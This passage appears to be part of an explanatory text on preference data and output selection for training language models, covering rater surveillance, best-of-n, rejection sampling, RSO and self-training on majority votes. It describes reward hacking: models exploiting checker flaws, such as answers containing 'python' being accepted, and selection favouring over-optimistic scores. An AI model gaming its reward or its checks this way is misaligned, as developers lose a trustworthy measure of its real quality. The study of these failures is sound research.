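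In Europe the dispute is about surveillance. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria under the EU's data protection law, and summarised them in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaints allege that Outlier uses up to 19 trackers and records keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole work session. Workers also have to submit identity documents and videos of their faces, sometimes repeatedly and without explanation.

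*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. As of early November, no regulator had found that Scale broke the law.

### Raters who use AI

Vendors sell human judgment, so they forbid contractors to use AI, but some use it anyway. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, two of whom knew of dismissals for this reason. One said colleagues lost their jobs over it "all the time". Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor told 404 Media that it invests heavily in detection and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete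 a task.

Time pressure seems to be one cause. The retail specialist whose limit fell to three and a half hours had to write requests that a chatbot would fail. She switched off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so they couldn't answer it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI and had it rewrite the text if it did.

These accounts don't establish how common AI use is, and dismissals are a poor guide because they include only the people reviewers catch. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others' work. Reviewers aren't allowed to use AI-detection software, which is unreliable according to an internal document. They look for repetitive wording, overuse of dashes and work that arrives very quickly, and they don't tell the contractor what made them suspicious. Honest workers could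 therefore struggle to contest a mistake, especially if the time limit forced them to hurry.

These clues work better for written critiques than for choices. Someone who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better and then clicks the one it picks leaves no prose to inspect. Requiring a short written reason, as NVIDIA does, gives reviewers something to check, though a chatbot can write the reason too.

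AI-assisted ratings are not necessarily bad, since a strong model may judge some questions better than a tired person, but raters who copy the same chatbot are not giving independent opinions. If two of three raters copy it, its choice always wins the majority vote, and their high agreement would make the data look more reliable.

Copying also distorts comparisons between human and AI judges. Suppose a chatbot agrees with people 65% of the time, but 20% of the "human" labels are copies of the chatbot's own choices. Measured agreement rises to 72%, because the chatbot always agrees with the copied labels. A company that relied on this figure might replace its raters too soon.

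### Random and deliberately bad ratings

One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they had either ignored the responses and chosen at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor wanted to sabotage the models but doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

That doubt is largely justified if such raters are rare and spread evenly through the data. Suppose careful raters pick the better response with probability $p$, so that their lead over a coin toss is $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$. If a share $s$ of the labels comes from people who choose at random, the lead shrinks to

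$$(1 - s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If the same share comes from people who try to pick the worse response, and who can tell the two apart as well as anyone else, the lead becomes

$$(1 - 2s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Deliberate sabotage therefore does twice as much damage per rater as random choice. With careful raters right 84% of the time and $s$ at 10%, accuracy falls to 80.6% with random choices and 77.2% with sabotage. For close calls, the number of comparisons a developer needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the lead, so random choosers would raise it by about 23% and saboteurs by about 56%. To reverse the order of two responses, saboteurs would have to supply more than half of the labels.

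One person's rankings could more easily skew the reward model in a small part of the dataset. A specialised project may have only a few people who can judge questions in a given language or branch of medicine. If one of them supplies most of the labels in that area, the reward model could learn the wrong preferences there while its overall accuracy barely changes.

Having several people judge each pair limits the harm one bad rater can do. Under NVIDIA's rule of using only the three closest judgments, one saboteur among five raters would usually have no effect. Collecting one judgment per pair costs less but requires other safeguards, such as including pairs for which the researchers already know the answer. The developer also has to record who made each choice. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset lacks that record, so anyone who trains on it cannot find one bad rater's labels and remove them.

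## Selecting outputs with a reward model

A developer that has paid for a set of comparisons can train a reward model on them and use it to score any number of new responses. The assistant writes many responses to each new prompt, and the developer keeps those with the highest scores. Nobody reads these responses, but the scores still depend on what raters chose earlier. If raters favoured long answers, the selected responses will tend to be long too.

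Patel (2025) explains in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that a preference model saves labour because people only need to label enough examples to train it. The model can then pick the best response to each prompt for them.

Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI trained WebGPT's reward model on only about 16,000 human comparisons. For each question, the largest version of the system wrote 64 answers and returned the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred these answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time. When the team used the reward model for reinforcement learning instead, raters preferred the new model's answers to the original's 58% of the time. Doing both helped little more than selection alone. One possible reason is that 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites before returning an answer.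 The reward model may also have been less reliable on text from reinforcement learning, since few of its training comparisons included any.

### Best-of-n and KL divergence

Developers call this method best-of-n: sample n responses and keep the one with the highest score. To describe how far it moves the output away from the original model, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives response $y$ the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and the probability after selection is $\pi(y)$, then

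$$\text{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing, and it grows as some responses become much more likely than before. RLHF normally uses the same measure to penalise drift from the fine-tuned model.

Suppose a model writes only two summaries, A and B, each half the time, and A has the higher score. Best-of-2 returns B only if both draws are B, so the probability of A rises to 75%. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.75 ln 1.5 + 0.25 ln 0.5, or about 0.13.

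For any model and any way of scoring,

$$\text{KL} \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 0.19 for n = 2, 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64. To see where this comes from, give every possible response a percentile $u$, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The percentile of one random response is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n responses has the probability density $n u^{n-1}$, which is also the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The KL divergence is therefore the average of $\ln n + (n-1)\ln u$ over the selected responses. For these, the average of $\ln u$ is $-1/n$, and the formula follows.

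The formula is exact only if no two responses tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with the true KL divergence for small sets of equally likely responses, where the gap can be large. With ten such responses, the true KL cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30, because selection can at most return the best one every time, but the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64.

The ratio $n u^{n-1}$ is at most $n$, so best-of-4 can't make any response more than four times as likely as it was before selection. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because each update starts from the model that the previous update produced.

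### Why quantity can beat judgment

A reward model is usually a worse judge than a careful person, but it can look at far more responses. To see when this is worth it, suppose that scores and true quality are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and rise together in a straight-line relationship, with correlation $\rho$. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. A response with a score of $s$ then has an expected quality of $\rho s$, so selecting the highest score gives

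$$\text{expected gain} = \rho \times \text{expected maximum of } n \text{ draws from a normal distribution}.$$

A person choosing among four responses at $\rho = 0.8$ gains 0.8 × 1.03 = 0.82 standard deviations of quality, while a reward model choosing among 64 at $\rho = 0.5$ gains 0.5 × 2.34 = 1.17.

| Responses (n) | KL at most | Expected top score | Gain at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
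| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

The reward model overtakes the person at 13 responses, even though it is less accurate on a single pair. In this statistical model, the chance of choosing the better of two random responses is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is about 80% for the person and 67% for the reward model.

Reading all 64 responses would raise the person's gain to about 1.9. But if the prompt takes one minute to read and each response takes two, this would take more than two hours and cost about $65 at $30 an hour. Reading four responses takes nine minutes and costs $4.50.

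Extra responses add less and less. Going from 64 to 1,000 adds only 0.45 standard deviations for almost 16 times as much sampling. The winning score also exaggerates the winner's quality, because selection favours lucky errors as well as good responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work this out for a score that equals true quality plus independent random noise. The share of the winner's lead that is real is

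$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}} = \rho^2.$$

At $\rho = 0.5$, only a quarter of the lead is real.

The same arithmetic applies to biases. If the score has a correlation of 0.3 with length, best-of-2 responses are on average 0.17 standard deviations longer than usual, and best-of-64 responses are 0.70 standard deviations longer. A bias that hardly matters in one comparison can therefore have a visible effect when the reward model selects from many responses.

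### Training on the selected responses

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, so a company that uses it to answer customers has to generate n responses to every question. It can avoid this by fine-tuning the model on the selected responses. Developers usually call this method rejection sampling, though statisticians use the term for something more specific.

Lambert describes how a developer can keep either the highest-scoring response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. In his example, with five prompts and four responses to each, the five highest-scoring responses overall include two to one prompt and none to another. Selecting across prompts can therefore leave difficult prompts out of the training data. The scores may also not be comparable across prompts, since a reward model normally learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt.

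Several projects in 2023 used versions of this method. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) sampled several responses per prompt, fine-tuned the model on the best one, and repeated the process with the improved model. At Google DeepMind, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) introduced a related method in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. ReST has one stage that adds the model's own responses to the dataset and another that trains the model on that data, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). It can keep every response above a set score instead of only the best. Meta combined best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning for Llama 2, according to *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023).

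Most of RAFT's improvement in reward came from the first 8 responses per prompt. Dong and colleagues applied it to LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, with a reward model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. The average reward rose from 0.77 to 2.18 with 8 responses per prompt, 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32. These scores may overstate the improvement because they come from the same reward model that selected the training data. Seven people therefore compared the results on 100 prompts without knowing which model wrote each response. They preferred the 32-response version to the 8-response version on 40 prompts and the reverse on 24, with 36 ties. They also preferred the 32-response version to the better of two models trained by reinforcement learning, by 44 prompts to 32. With only 100 prompts, both results could be partly due to chance.

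RAFT also needed less memory and time than the reinforcement learning it was compared with. Generating, scoring and fine-tuning are separate steps, so only one model has to be in memory at a time instead of four. Training took about 7 hours with 32 responses per prompt, while the fastest reinforcement learning run took 8.7 hours. Developers can also reuse the selected responses to train other models. GPT-Neo-2.7B, a smaller model, reached a higher reward when it trained on LLaMA's selected responses than on its own.

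To check whether the reward model helps, Lambert suggests fine-tuning a second model on randomly chosen responses from the same pool. If this model performs as well as the one trained on the reward model's selections, any improvement came from the extra fine-tuning, not the scores.

### Statistical rejection sampling

Best-of-n relies on the reward model completely: a response that scores slightly below the winner has no chance of selection. Liu and colleagues at Google developed a softer method called RSO (statistical rejection sampling optimization). It accepts a response with a probability that depends on how far its reward falls below the highest one:

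$$P(\text{accept}) = \exp\left(\frac{r - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula comes from the ideal model in the derivation of DPO, which balances high rewards against drift from a reference model. For response $y$, the ratio of the ideal model's probability to the reference model's is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The ratio is largest for the response with the highest reward, where it equals $e^{\,r_{\max}/\beta}/Z(x)$. Dividing each response's ratio by this maximum gives its acceptance probability, and $Z(x)$ cancels out. The reference model generates each response with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the response is then accepted with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. The accepted responses therefore appear in the same proportions as they would if the ideal model had generated them.

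Suppose four responses have rewards of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0. At $\beta = 0.5$, the second has an acceptance probability of exp(−0.5/0.5), or 37%.

| Reward | β = 5 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| −1.0 | 55% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |

For each response, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the response if the number is below its acceptance probability. After each pass through the pool, it removes the accepted responses and recalculates the probabilities using the highest remaining reward. If it accepted only the first response, the probabilities for the next pass would be 100%, 14% and 0.7%. It continues making passes until it has accepted enough responses.

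With $\beta$ close to zero, the method accepts almost only the top response in each pass, so it becomes best-of-n. With a very large $\beta$, it accepts nearly everything, and the reward model has almost no influence on which responses it keeps. A developer should therefore choose a smaller $\beta$ the more accurate the reward model is. The highest reward over all possible responses is unknown, so Liu and colleagues used the highest among 64 samples, which makes the method an approximation that improves with more samples.

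### How raters judged RSO

Liu and colleagues tested RSO on Reddit summaries, using the human comparisons from OpenAI's summarisation project, and on dialogue, using the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Their 11-billion-parameter reward model predicted people's choices correctly 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for dialogue. The model they were training had 770 million parameters and generated 64 responses to each prompt, from which RSO selected eight. The researchers split these into four pairs, used the reward model to pick the better response in each, and trained the smaller model on the results with the DPO loss.

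The researchers compared RSO with two simpler methods. One trained a model with DPO directly on the human comparisons. The other used the same reward model to label pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model, but without RSO's selection step. Three raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, judged each set of responses, which had one from each of the three models. They scored each response from 1 to 5 and chose the best, and the researchers took the majority choice and the average score.

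| Training data | Reddit: chosen as best | Reddit: average score | Dialogue: chosen as best | Dialogue: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 21% | 3.84 | 15% | 3.04 |
| Ordinary responses, labelled by the reward model | 10% | 3.74 | 22% | 3.21 |
| RSO | 48% | 4.02 | 31% | 3.37 |

The percentages don't add up to 100% because raters sometimes had no single favourite. Repeating the experiment with a different loss gave the same order on both tasks.

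RSO came first on both tasks. On Reddit, training directly on human comparisons came second and training on the reward model's labels came third, but in dialogue the order was reversed. Replacing human labels with a reward model's labels therefore does not reliably improve results by itself. The reward model can label the assistant's own responses, whereas the human labels cover responses from other models, but its labels introduce mistakes that human labels avoid.

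The quality of the human labels may explain why the balance differed. Anthropic's crowd workers agreed with researchers less often than OpenAI's summary raters did, so averaging out errors with a reward model would help more in dialogue. The replies in HH-RLHF may also have suited Google's small model less well than the Reddit summaries did. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

RSO's advantage over ordinary responses is easier to interpret because the same reward model labelled both. RSO gave the reward model better candidates to compare, and labelling more ordinary responses didn't have the same effect. On the Reddit task, an AI judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the reference summaries 68.8% of the time when the team used pairs from all 64 ordinary responses, and 71.9% of the time when it used RSO with only eight responses.

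The benefit may be smaller for stronger models. With an 11-billion-parameter assistant, the AI judge's score on Reddit rose only from 85.0% with direct training to 86.0% with RSO, although in dialogue it still rose from 52.8% to 70.3%. But the AI judge is an imperfect measure. In the small-model experiment, it rated ordinary responses slightly above direct training on Reddit, while human raters chose direct training twice as often.

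### Overoptimization

If a developer selects hard enough on an imperfect score, the score keeps rising while true quality stops improving or falls. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. Measuring it requires judgments of true quality at many levels of selection, which would be very expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as true quality. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then selected responses with a small model and scored those responses with the large one.

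With best-of-n, the true gain followed a simple curve:

$$\text{gain} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The team chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. With larger reward models, the gain peaked higher and declined more slowly.

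Random noise alone wouldn't cause a decline, because in the normal model above each extra response still adds a little true quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to unusual responses. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may give high scores to answers far longer than any it trained on, and heavy selection will pick those answers. OpenAI had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, where optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

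### How many human comparisons selection needs

The number of comparisons used to train a reward model limits how heavily it can be used to select outputs. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, regardless of model size. Above that number, more comparisons improved results and reduced overoptimization. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while repeating the same ones four times made no difference.

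In WebGPT, doubling the number of human comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 0.4.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for a formula that links the number of comparisons $M$ to the best achievable gain. They imagine each response as a random draw from a normal distribution, with comparisons as the only clue to which draws are high. A model can't gain much if it stays close to the original, or if it has few comparisons to go by. They prove that the gain can grow only about as fast as

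$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ \text{KL})}.$$

The smaller of KL and $\ln M$ limits the improvement. If KL is much smaller than $\ln M$, more selection could still improve the outputs, and if it is much larger, further selection risks overoptimization. For best-of-n with many responses, KL is about $\ln n - 1$, so a developer with ten times as many comparisons could use roughly ten times as many responses per prompt.

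To test the formula, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them to select from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For each smaller model, they recorded the highest true gain at any number of responses. With the smallest model, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the result is strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

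If the peak gain were proportional to the square root of $\ln M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 12%. At $2.50 per comparison, the cost would rise from $25,000 to $250,000. The first few thousand human labels therefore add far more to the gain than later ones of the same kind.

When Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the gain still grew with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though the fit was slightly worse.

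Both sets of experiments used a large reward model in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues list testing with human preferences as future work. The reward model also leaves out the biases that raters share, which more comparisons from the same people won't correct.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest protection is weaker selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses soft best-of-n, which draws one of the n responses at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. With the four rewards above and $\beta = 0.5$, it would return the top response 70% of the time, the next one 26%, and the other two 4% and 0.2%. These probabilities are RSO's acceptance probabilities, scaled to add up to 100%. Other researchers have had mixed success combining several reward models, which they hoped would not all make the same mistakes.

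Soft selection helps only modestly in some settings. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, where it chose among 75 possible actions by their predicted safety and usefulness. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too optimistic. The paper compared four degrees of softness with ordinary best-of-n, and no single setting worked best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations across all the kinds of error it introduced.

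*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) assumes that reward models fail on responses unlike their training data. Its tests use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, so responses can be checked against them instead of being judged by another reward model. As the number of responses grew, accuracy rose and then fell with standard best-of-n, but kept rising with the study's "caution" method, which lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses.

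Developers can also collect fresh human comparisons during training and use them to update the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning, where the true gain follows $d\,(a - b\ln d)$, with different values of $a$ and $b$. If a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, training a new reward model for each, the final gain rises by $b\,d\ln k$. Going from one round to four would add twice as much as going from one to two. The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, which the team didn't test. New rounds don't reduce the part of the score that is random noise.

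### Current use

As of November 2026, Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used methods of preference training but one of the least documented. Successful projects have used 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, usually with sampling temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0, and some developers include responses from several models. The method can follow supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or training on problems with checkable answers. Developers have no standard recipe and have published few details of their settings, so outsiders can't tell how much the method has contributed to the leading models.

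According to Lambert, related techniques are also common in the "Pro" tiers of chatbots, which use extra computing power to answer each question.

The same procedure works with scores that don't come from human comparisons. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2027) apply it to a system that recommends products. They sample several explanations of a customer's interests and keep the one that most improves the prediction of the product the customer chose next. If none improves it, they discard them all.

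## Selecting outputs without human labels

A reward model picks the responses that raters would probably like, so its choices still depend on human comparisons. Other methods build training pairs without preference labels. A program can check whether an answer is correct, compare responses with one another, measure the model's confidence in them, or record which model wrote each one. People still supply some of what these methods need, such as answer keys and software tests, but a program can check any number of responses against the same answer key.

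### Correctness checks

For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the known answer. For code, it runs the response on test inputs. The developer then pairs a response that passes with one that fails and trains on the pair as if a rater had preferred the passing one.

Lambert describes a shortcut for creating preference pairs about formatting instructions. A developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then asks again without that condition. Both poems go into the dataset as responses to the first request, with the second poem marked as rejected. In Lambert's example, the second poem was also the weaker one, so training on such a pair can affect more than how well a model follows the formatting rule.

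A problem gives a pair only if some responses pass and others fail. If each of $k$ responses is correct with probability $p$, the chance of that is

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k.$$

Eight responses have a 99% chance of including both a right and a wrong answer when the model is right half the time, but only an 8% chance when it is right 1% or 99% of the time, so very easy and very hard problems add few pairs. When Prasad, Yuan and colleagues first built pairs this way with Llama 3 8B in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024), they got about 4,400 from 6,700 school mathematics problems and 2,700 from the same number of competition problems.

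Checkers also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of them in *Checking the Checkers*. A program that only compares text will reject "0.5" if the reference answer is "1/2". In one audit, four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Software tests tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong solutions, because they cover only some of what a program should do. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, an automated attacker found a wrong solution that passed the tests.

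Suppose a checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong responses and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones. The average reward for a right response then exceeds that for a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1, and a checker with a $J$ of 0 gives no information. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ was 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its $J$ was 0.50.

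This difference affects how many preference pairs are ordered correctly. If half of all responses are correct and the errors are random, 91% of the rule-based checker's pairs rank a right answer above a wrong one, and the other 9% contain two right answers. With the language model, only 57% of pairs are in the right order, 6% are reversed, and 37% contain two right or two wrong answers.

Training can still work when many rewards are wrong at random. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and an Alibaba Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Errors that the model can learn to exploit do far more damage. When a checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Another model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected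 answers in English.

Even an accurate checker tests only part of a response. A response may reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning, and code that passes every test may be unreadable.

### Majority votes

Without an answer key, a developer can sample many responses to a question and treat the most common final answer as correct. This works if the model's mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and three wrong answers have 0.2 each, a single response is wrong more often than not, but the right answer is usually the most common in a large sample. If one wrong answer has a probability of 0.5 instead, this method will usually select it over the right answer, and more samples make this more likely.

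| Responses | Right answer wins if three wrong answers have 0.2 each | Right answer wins if one wrong answer has 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 64 | About 95% | About 20% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

The model is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone doesn't tell a developer whether voting will help.

Prasad and colleagues at Meta turned votes into preference pairs. They sampled eight responses to each problem, chose one with the most common answer and rejected one with the least common. They usually kept a pair only if the winning answer had at least half the votes. They weighted each pair by the difference in votes divided by the number of responses, so close votes count for less in training. A 5–1 result among eight responses gets a weight of 0.5.

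The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B after two rounds of training on pairs from different sources. GSM8K contains the school problems and MATH contains the competition problems.

| Source of the pairs | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| ArmoRM, a public reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| Majority votes | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Known correct answers | 64.3% | 20.3% |

Votes did nearly as well as the answer key and better than the reward model ArmoRM, even though ArmoRM's training had included human labels on MATH solutions. ArmoRM more often ranked a wrong answer above a right one, while votes more often produced a tie, which the method ignores. On MATH, requiring 50% of the votes gave 1,800 pairs and an accuracy of 17.4% after one round. A 10% threshold gave more pairs (6,700) but lower accuracy (15.4%), and a 70% threshold left only 700 pairs and gave 14.8%.

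Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used votes for reinforcement learning in *TTRL*. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on test questions without showing it the answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and those that match the majority answer get a reward of 1. The votes change as the model trains. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 4.6% to 10.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

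At the start of the Qwen run, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of the AIME problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. If the majority answer is 12, and both 12 and 15 are wrong, a response of 15 still correctly gets a reward of zero. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why training works despite so many wrong labels.

The 92% is less impressive than it looks because the model answered only about 13% of questions correctly at the start, so giving every response a 0 would have been right about 87% of the time. When the majority answer is wrong, every right response gets a 0 and some wrong ones get a 1, which makes $J$ negative. A better sign is that voting found the right answer nearly three times as often as a single response did.

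### Why training on votes can collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain what happens when training on votes continues. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer. If training fully solved the usual problem of high reward with little drift, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

where $\beta$ is the price of drifting. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 50% rises to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. Actual updates cover only part of each step, but they go in the same direction, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right.

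He et al. trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 problems. At first, training on answers chosen by vote worked as well as training on known answers. Later, the model agreed with itself more and more while its accuracy fell. Changing the settings only delayed this collapse, and the most stable run lasted about 1,000 steps. Training on small sets of problems avoided it, which may be why the method works on a single test.

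*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) provides direct evidence that wrong majority answers cause the collapse in accuracy. When the researchers removed the wrong majority labels from training, accuracy stopped collapsing. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) adds that errors can spread between problems. If a model slightly favours a certain number as an answer, votes on every problem can reinforce that habit at once, whereas knowledge specific to one problem is reinforced only by votes on that problem.

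Average accuracy can hide some of the damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models were trained on their own votes. The models stopped solving 21.6% of problems and newly solved only 0.7%, although their average accuracy stayed flat or rose. A developer can limit the damage by checking popular answers with an outside tool, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, but only for problems that a tool can check.

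### Spurious rewards

A model's improvement after training on votes doesn't prove that it learned anything from them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, some deliberately useless, and measured the gain on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer | 27.1 |
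| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, with rewards assigned at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. They nearly always failed on Llama and on OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Shao and colleagues also tested TTRL on a wider range of models and found that it often did not improve those outside the Qwen family.

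They traced part of the effect to Qwen's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses contained such code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with any of the useless rewards, around 90% or more of responses contained code. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added only about 8 percentage points to overall accuracy, so the habit can't be the whole explanation.

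In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, the part of the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Clipping can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, even if the rewards carry no information. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues instead that the training makes Qwen retrieve memorised answers. In support, Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, the rewards other than those for correct answers changed Qwen's accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

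Some of the reported gains may also come from poor measurement of the starting model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported scores for the untrained models well below the official ones. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had when properly tested. Training may have taught these models little more than how to format an answer. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes that Qwen-Math's starting scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

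These results weaken the case for TTRL more than the case for Prasad and colleagues' preference pairs. Their experiments used Llama, which rarely benefits from useless rewards, and pairs from votes clearly outperformed pairs from a reward model, so the choice of responses mattered. But they didn't test random pairs. The same control would be useful in studies of human rankings, because if a model improves with any labels, its improvement doesn't measure how much the human labels added.

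### Consensus for free text

Two good translations of a sentence may not share a single phrase, so counting identical answers doesn't work. Minimum Bayes risk selection instead keeps the response most similar to the others. Given responses $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ and a measure of similarity $u$, it selects

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} u(y_i, y_j).$$

The average estimates how similar a response is to a random response from the model. Suppose translations A and B have a similarity of 0.8, A and C 0.7, and B and C 0.4. Excluding self-similarity, A averages 0.75, B 0.60 and C 0.55, so the rule picks A. If $u$ is 1 for identical final answers and 0 otherwise, the method becomes a majority vote.

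In machine translation, researchers have replaced human rankings by sampling several translations, ordering them by their average similarity to one another, and training with DPO on pairs from the ordering. Human judgment may still enter through the similarity measure, since COMET, a common choice, was trained on people's ratings of translations. The method also needs many comparisons, because 64 translations make 2,016 pairs.

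Another method, EMPO, groups responses by meaning and rewards each response according to the size of its group. If five of eight responses have the same meaning, each of the five gets a reward of 5/8.

Both methods can repeat a common mistake. If most summaries of an article misstate its main finding, the rule will probably select one of them, but a rater who reads the article could choose an accurate one. If a user asks for a story, the response most similar to the others is likely to be the least original. He and colleagues note that many general tasks have no suitable criterion for a vote.

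### The model's own confidence

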